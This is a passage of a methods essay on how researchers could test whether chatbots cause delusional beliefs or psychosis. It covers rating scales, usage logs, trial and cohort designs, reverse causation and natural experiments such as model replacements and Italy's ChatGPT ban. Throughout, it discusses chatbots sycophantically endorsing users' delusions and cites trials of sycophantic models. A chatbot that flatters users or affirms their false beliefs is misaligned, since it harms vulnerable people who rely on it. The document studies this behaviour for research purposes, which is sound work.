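To test the belief claim, researchers need to detect changes in conviction that fall well short of psychosis. The Peters Delusions Inventory has 21 yes-or-no questions about unusual ideas, such as whether things on television seem to have been written especially for you. For each "yes", the person rates distress, preoccupation and conviction from 1 to 5. According to *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style*, the ratings for each dimension add up to a score of 0 to 105.

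The choice of scoring method can reverse a result. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* divides each total by the number of beliefs endorsed. Suppose a woman starts with four odd beliefs, each with a conviction of 3. After a month with a chatbot, she has dropped three but is certain of the fourth, with a conviction of 5. Her total falls from 12 to 5, while her average rises from 3 to 5. The average captures the change that matters here. Researchers should choose the scoring method before they see the data.

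Researchers also need to decide which dimension of delusions to measure. *The neurobiology of schizotypy* cites evidence that distress separates clinical delusions from harmless odd beliefs better than the number of beliefs does. But distress can fall as a grandiose delusion grows, so a study that relied on distress could wrongly record some people as improving. Clinicians identified grandiose beliefs in 58 of the 102 accounts with delusions that Morrin and colleagues analysed.

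The delusions section of the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales is better for following a single belief. Participants sum up the belief in a sentence, then answer six questions about conviction, preoccupation, distress and disruption to their lives, each scored from 0 to 4. Researchers could repeat this every week and compare the answers with what the chatbot wrote in between.

Testing the illness claim requires a diagnosis. Clinics for people at high risk of psychosis mostly use two structured interviews, the SIPS and the CAARMS, which define when someone has crossed into psychosis. Hospital records are cheaper and cover far more people, but they depend on what a doctor chose to write down. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, the Vanderbilt study, used the same notes to identify chatbot use, the illness, and whether the use had worsened the illness,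 so these were not measured independently. In a causal study, one team should date the episode without knowing about chatbot use, and another should measure the use without knowing who became ill.

### Measuring chatbot use

People remember their screen time badly. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of estimates were within 5% of the logged time. Random errors would mostly hide a real effect, but these errors aren't random. A review cited in *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* found larger errors in people who were more depressed or lonely.

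Errors in recalling screen use can make it appear linked to illness. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared tracking software with self-reports from 495 adolescents. Social media use correlated with internalising symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, when the adolescents recalled their use over the past year, but not when the software measured it. Hindsight after a psychotic episode could distort recall further.

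Time-stamped logs don't depend on users' memory, and they also record what the chatbot wrote. Researchers can use them to measure hours of use, how much of that use happened at night, and how often the chatbot endorsed a delusion. They should measure these separately, because three hours of help with a spreadsheet is a very different exposure from three hours of agreement about a conspiracy. Labelling endorsements requires the methods that Moore and colleagues used, so the labels will contain the same kinds of errors.

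Logs can also be incomplete, because a user may delete a conversation or continue it with another company's chatbot. Moore and colleagues could not estimate which model nine of their 19 participants had used, so those nine would have to be left out of any comparison between models. With participants' consent, researchers can use software on their devices to record the time spent in every chatbot app, and get the content of the conversations from exported logs.

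### Trials that would be ethical

Random assignment is the best protection against confounders and reverse causation, because it leaves only chance differences between the groups at the start. Researchers could not ethically give people at risk of psychosis a more sycophantic chatbot than they would otherwise use, but they can still randomly assign some of them a version that might be safer.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trial lasting several weeks is practical. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic group ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a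 seven-point scale), but no more certain of their own views. None of the reported outcomes measured delusions, and the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so it could not build on ideas from earlier ones.

A trial of the belief claim could recruit people who are already discussing an unusual idea with a chatbot but are not psychotic. Half would keep the default model, and half would get a version that questions implausible claims. Memory would work normally for both groups. Detecting a difference in conviction of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on social satisfaction, would take roughly 390 people per group, which is easily feasible.

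The trial depends on participants keeping to the chatbot they were assigned, and many may not want to. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Participants who dislike being questioned could open a rival app, though researchers would see this in device records. If endorsement multiplies the rate of psychosis by 1.5, and a quarter of the less agreeable group switches back to an agreeable chatbot, the ratio between the two groups' rates falls to 1.33. A trial of the illness claim would then need twice as many episodes to detect the difference. Excluding the people who switch would make the comparison less reliable still, because they may be the ones whose beliefs are growing.

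Another trial could ask consenting heavy users to stop using chatbots after 10 p.m. for a month. If they slept better and became less preoccupied than a group without the limit, chatbot use at night was probably doing harm. But the trial couldn't show whether the harm came from the replies or the lost sleep. A trial with four groups could separate these effects by assigning people to the default model or a less agreeable one, each with or without the night limit. Participants would know about the limit and might expect to feel better, so a sleep tracker and an interviewer who didn't know which group they were in would be more convincing than a questionnaire alone.

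Companies could run far larger trials because they already run A/B tests, which give different versions of a chatbot to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Suppose a safer version cut the weekly share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07%, OpenAI's figure, to 0.056%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a trial would need about 500,000 users per group, or a million in all, which is roughly one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users.

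The weakness of such a test is that its outcome is also measured from text. Users whose delusions the chatbot challenges may stop mentioning them or leave, which would lower the flagged share even if nobody was any better. If the groups differed in how many people left or how much they wrote, that would be a warning sign. The company could then survey a random sample from both groups, including people who had left, or ask them for permission to link their accounts to health records.

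All these trials need safeguards. Participants at risk of psychosis may lose the ability to consent partway through, so they should agree beforehand on whom to contact. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial, and researchers who read logs as they arrive need a rule for when to call a clinician. Taking a chatbot away can also do harm. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who relied on ChatGPT to manage their mental health, and a user whose support system "disappeared" when an update changed the chatbot's replies. A trial of reduced use should therefore offer both groups the same human support, so that the support doesn't explain any difference between them.

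### Following people at high risk

Some people can't or won't accept random assignment, and a company may refuse to supply a modified model. Researchers can then recruit people before they become ill, collect their logs, and record who becomes psychotic. The number of episodes, more than the number of participants, determines whether such a study can detect an effect. With a 5% threshold for false positives, 80% power and two groups of equal size, the number needed to detect a 1.5-fold rate is:

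4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 1.5)² ≈ 191 episodes

Here 1.96 comes from the false-positive threshold and 0.84 from the power, and ln 1.5 is the natural logarithm of the rate ratio. The next table converts the number of episodes into a number of people, using the general-population rate of 26.6 per 100,000 a year and a risk of 15% a year for people at clinical high risk.

| True rate ratio | Episodes needed | Person-years in the general population | High-risk people followed for a year |
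|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 945 | 3.2 million | 5,800 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 570,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 65 | 160,000 | 310 |

The 15% figure is sound as an average. *Transition to Psychosis in Individuals at Clinical High Risk* (Salazar De Pablo, Radua and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies from specialist services and found that 15% of patients became psychotic within a year (95% confidence interval 13% to 16%) and 25% within three years. *Transition to psychosis in randomized clinical trials* (Salazar de Pablo, Davies and colleagues, 2021) found about 14% at one year in both observational studies and the control groups of trials, so people who join trials don't seem to be at lower risk than patients in observational studies.

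The risk of psychosis varies widely between clinics. *Discriminative validity of Clinical High-Risk Status for Psychosis among help-seekers* lists one study in which two of 51 patients became psychotic within a year, and another in which 72 of 434 did within six months. At the first study's rate, about 4% a year, the proposed study would need nearly 4,000 people instead of 1,000. Strict entry criteria also matter, because in the second study none of the 494 people who sought help but didn't meet the criteria became psychotic within six months.

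Groups of equal size are also unrealistic. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 22% of young people with high symptom scores used AI several times a day. If 22% of a clinical cohort were heavy users, the study would need about 280 episodes and 1,700 people. The studies in the 2023 meta-analysis averaged about 70 patients each, so many clinics would have to work together.

A cohort study can show cause only if the researchers have measured everything that affects both heavy chatbot use and psychosis, or enough of it to make the groups comparable. Hudon and Stip's list of risk factors is a reasonable start. An unmeasured factor could by itself make the rate of psychosis look 1.5 times as high in heavy users if it was about 2.4 times as common among them and raised the risk of psychosis about 2.4-fold. Stimulant use might well meet both conditions.

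Even a convincing result would apply only to people like the participants. The Danish student had no psychiatric history before his episode, so he would probably never have attended such a clinic. A cohort of high-risk patients can show whether chatbots increase the risk for people who are already vulnerable, but not whether they make previously healthy people ill.

### How reverse causation defeats a simple comparison

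Suppose that chatbots are harmless and that 150 of 1,000 high-risk patients will become psychotic within a year whatever they do. Normally, one patient in five uses chatbots heavily. But in the month before an episode, restlessness and odd ideas lead half of those about to become ill to use them heavily. A study's result would then depend on when the researchers measured use.

| When researchers measure use | Heavy users who became psychotic | Others who became psychotic | Ratio |
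|---|---|---|---|
| In the month before the episode | 75 of 245 (31%) | 75 of 755 (10%) | 3.1 |
| Six months before | 30 of 200 (15%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 1.0 |

In the first row, a harmless chatbot seems to triple the risk. (Patients who stayed well have no episode, so the researchers would measure their use over a matching month.) A larger study would make this false result more precise but would not correct it.

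The second row uses a lagged exposure, meaning researchers ignore the most recent use and test whether earlier use predicts later illness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) used the same logic and surveyed people who use chatbots for company at two points in time. Those who used the chatbot more intensely in the first survey reported more companionship and more personal disclosure in the second. Companionship and disclosure in the first survey did not predict more intense use later. This is some evidence that intense use came first, although a third factor, such as loneliness, could still cause all three.

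The lag is hard to choose. First episodes can go untreated for a year or more, and if early illness lasts longer than the lag, some reverse causation remains. But a long lag would also exclude any harm that a chatbot does quickly. Pierre and colleagues reported the case of Ms. A, a grieving woman who was in hospital within days of first using a chatbot. Researchers should date the first symptom as well as the hospital admission, and report results for several lags. If the apparent effect disappears when they exclude the last month of use, either early illness was driving the use or the chatbot acts within weeks, and the cohort alone can't show which.

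Negative controls help to separate the effect of chatbots from bias. They are comparisons in which chatbots can have no effect, so any association must come from bias. For example, researchers could test whether heavy chatbot use this year is associated with unusual beliefs that the same people reported before they first used a chatbot. Chatbot use can't have caused those earlier beliefs, so a strong association would show that the heavy users were already different. Researchers could also use late-night music streaming as a control exposure. If streaming rises before an episode as sharply as chatbot use does, both are probably signs of sleeplessness.

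### Comparing people with themselves

A case-crossover study includes only people who became ill, and compares each person's chatbot use in the week before the first symptom with their use in an earlier, ordinary week. Inherited risk and childhood trauma don't change between the two weeks, so they can't confound the comparison. Suppose 40 patients used a chatbot heavily only in the week before their symptoms began, and 16 did so only in the ordinary week. The odds ratio would be 40 ÷ 16, or 2.5. Patients whose use was the same in both weeks don't affect it.

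This comparison works best for a trigger that acts fast, and it assumes that chatbot use would otherwise have been the same in both weeks. But chatbot use is growing, so it tends to be higher in the later week anyway. Running the same comparison on people who stayed well would show how much of the 2.5 comes from that growth. Early illness is a worse problem, because it can raise use before anyone notices a symptom. It shows up as a gradual rise in chatbot use over the preceding weeks, together with a similar rise in other night-time activity.

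A self-controlled case series uses the whole period of observation instead of two selected weeks. It suits the study of relapses in people who already have a psychotic illness, since their doctors see them often enough to date each one. Suppose each patient in a group had 10 weeks of heavy chatbot use and 40 weeks of light use, and the group had 120 relapses. If heavy use made no difference, about 24 relapses would fall in the heavy weeks. If 40 did, the relapse rate in the heavy weeks would be twice the rate in the light weeks.

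The usual form of the method requires that a relapse doesn't affect later chatbot use, but a patient who goes into hospital may lose access to his phone. Researchers can check for reverse causation by analysing the fortnight before each period of heavy use separately. If relapses were more common than usual in that fortnight, illness was probably leading to heavy use.

Neither design removes confounders that change quickly. A week of heavy use may also be a week of exams or missed medication, and researchers would need pharmacy records and a sleep tracker to know. With either design, researchers can also compare weeks with equal hours of use but different amounts of endorsement, which would test more directly whether the content of the replies matters.

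### Natural experiments

Sometimes a company or government changes people's access to a chatbot for reasons unrelated to anyone's health. In August 2025, for example, ChatGPT's default model switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Researchers could compare the rate of new delusional episodes per user before and after that date, with users of other chatbots as a control group. If no other change affected only one of the groups, a fall among ChatGPT users alone would be evidence that GPT-4o caused more episodes than GPT-5.

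However, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users who regarded GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute therapist objected so strongly to losing it that OpenAI temporarily restored it for paying users. Those who went back to it may have been the most attached, so a fairer comparison would be between everyone who had the option and everyone who didn't, whatever they chose. Losing the model may also have harmed some users, so episodes could rise after a change to a safer one. A short rise in the first weeks, concentrated in people who wrote about missing the old model, would suggest that the loss was the cause.

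The dates in the self-reports show how easily timing can mislead. Of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 86 included the month the harm began, and most of those fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that the sycophantic GPT-4o update and ChatGPT's memory across conversations both arrived in April, but add that the pattern may only reflect growing use. Another explanation is that the support group began collecting these accounts in August 2025. Symptoms lasted a median of four months, so many of the onsets would have fallen in spring and summer anyway. Because the update and memory arrived in the same month, dates alone also can't separate their effects. Researchers would have a much better comparison if a company released memory first to some countries or to randomly chosen users.

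Outages are less likely to depend on users' state of mind, but they last hours and delusions usually take longer to form, so outages are more useful for studying sleep. If heavy users sleep longer on nights when a chatbot fails, the chatbot was probably keeping them awake. The comparison fails if users move to another chatbot or if heavy demand caused the outage. Traffic records would show whether either happened.

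The best-known national ban is Italy's, which blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns and lasted about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the countries would have followed the same trend without the ban, which is doubtful if they were already diverging beforehand.

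Many Italians bypassed the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) estimates that the block raised the share of searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's location, by 20.6 percentage points in the first working week. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) finds that the ban affected output only briefly and attributes this to these workarounds.

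For psychosis, the ban would be uninformative even if everyone had obeyed it. At the average rate, Italy's 59 million people would have about 1,200 first episodes in four weeks, and chance alone could move that number by about 70. If one Italian in 50 was using ChatGPT, about 24 of those episodes would occur among users. Even if ChatGPT had doubled its users' risk, the ban would have prevented only about 24 additional episodes, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

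New American laws may be more useful because they last. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that California has required companion chatbots since January 2026 to remind young users every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Researchers could compare young people there with those in states without such a rule. But a company may find it simpler to show the reminders everywhere, which would remove the difference between states. Researchers should check when the reminders appeared in each state before interpreting a null result.

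### Studies under way and the data they need

The most relevant study in progress is at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In January 2026, UCSF (2026) announced that its psychiatrists would work with Stanford University to examine the chat logs of patients with mental illness. UCSF Magazine reported in its autumn issue that the team was inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to submit their logs. The researchers will compare the logs with the patients' mental health histories and treatment records. Karthik Sarma, who leads the study, hopes to find markers of an approaching crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents.

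If patients write faster and later at night before a manic episode, a company could act on that marker even if the chatbot did nothing to bring the episode on. Because treatment records have dates, the study could also support a case-crossover analysis if the researchers can date the first symptoms closely enough. The study would improve on the logs from the Human Line Project, because clinics can invite patients who don't think a chatbot harmed them. Patients who are embarrassed or suspicious may still refuse, and the team should report how they differ from those who agree.

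Sarma's group is also developing a questionnaire on problematic chatbot use, with questions about whether people prefer a chatbot to their friends or believe it over human experts. It could help researchers choose whom to follow, though people who are losing insight may answer inaccurately.

Most of the stronger designs need information that only companies have. Eric Lin, a psychiatrist at Stanford, told Mills Rodrigo that he wished for "more data transparency from the big model companies". The Human Line Project had collected almost 450 stories by June 2026, but collecting more stories can't replace a record of who received which version of a chatbot. For consenting participants, researchers need complete conversations with timestamps, the model version and system prompt behind each reply, and the saved memories in use at the time. For users in general, they need totals by version, region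 and hours of use, along with the dates of updates and outages. They also need the results of past A/B tests and the error rates of the systems that flag users in distress.

A hospital and a company could share data without publishing anyone's conversations by sending coded records to a secure research centre, where analysts would see linked data without names. Researchers should publish their plan before the analysis begins, and the company should have no power to block the results. Funding also deserves scrutiny because the field is so small. Hamilton Morrin and Thomas Pollak, who helped analyse the 185 accounts, declare OpenAI funding for other mental health research, though OpenAI had no role in the study of those accounts.

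### What each design can test

The table assumes that researchers carry out each design well and have access to the logs.

| Design | Output claim | Belief claim | Illness claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of a less agreeable model | Strong: same starting conditions, different model | Strong, with repeated ratings of conviction | Strong, but only with 1,000 or more high-risk participants |
| Trial of reduced use | Not a test | Limited: the replies change along with sleep and time alone | Could show harm from use as a whole, if large enough |
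| Company A/B test | Strong | Moderate, if the company also surveys those who leave | Strong only with linked health records |
| Cohort at clinical high risk | Describes what chatbots wrote | Moderate, with regular interviews | Moderate: hidden confounders remain |
| Case-crossover or self-controlled case series | Describes what chatbots wrote | Weak, unless researchers rate beliefs every week | Moderate for fast triggers and relapses |
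| Model replacement or memory launch | Strong, if testers send both versions the same messages | Moderate, if interviews began before the change | Moderate at best: other events may coincide |
| Outage or national ban | Not a test | Weak | Weak: too short and easy to get round |
| State law | Shows whether replies changed | Moderate, if companies apply it in only some states | Weak until several years of records exist |
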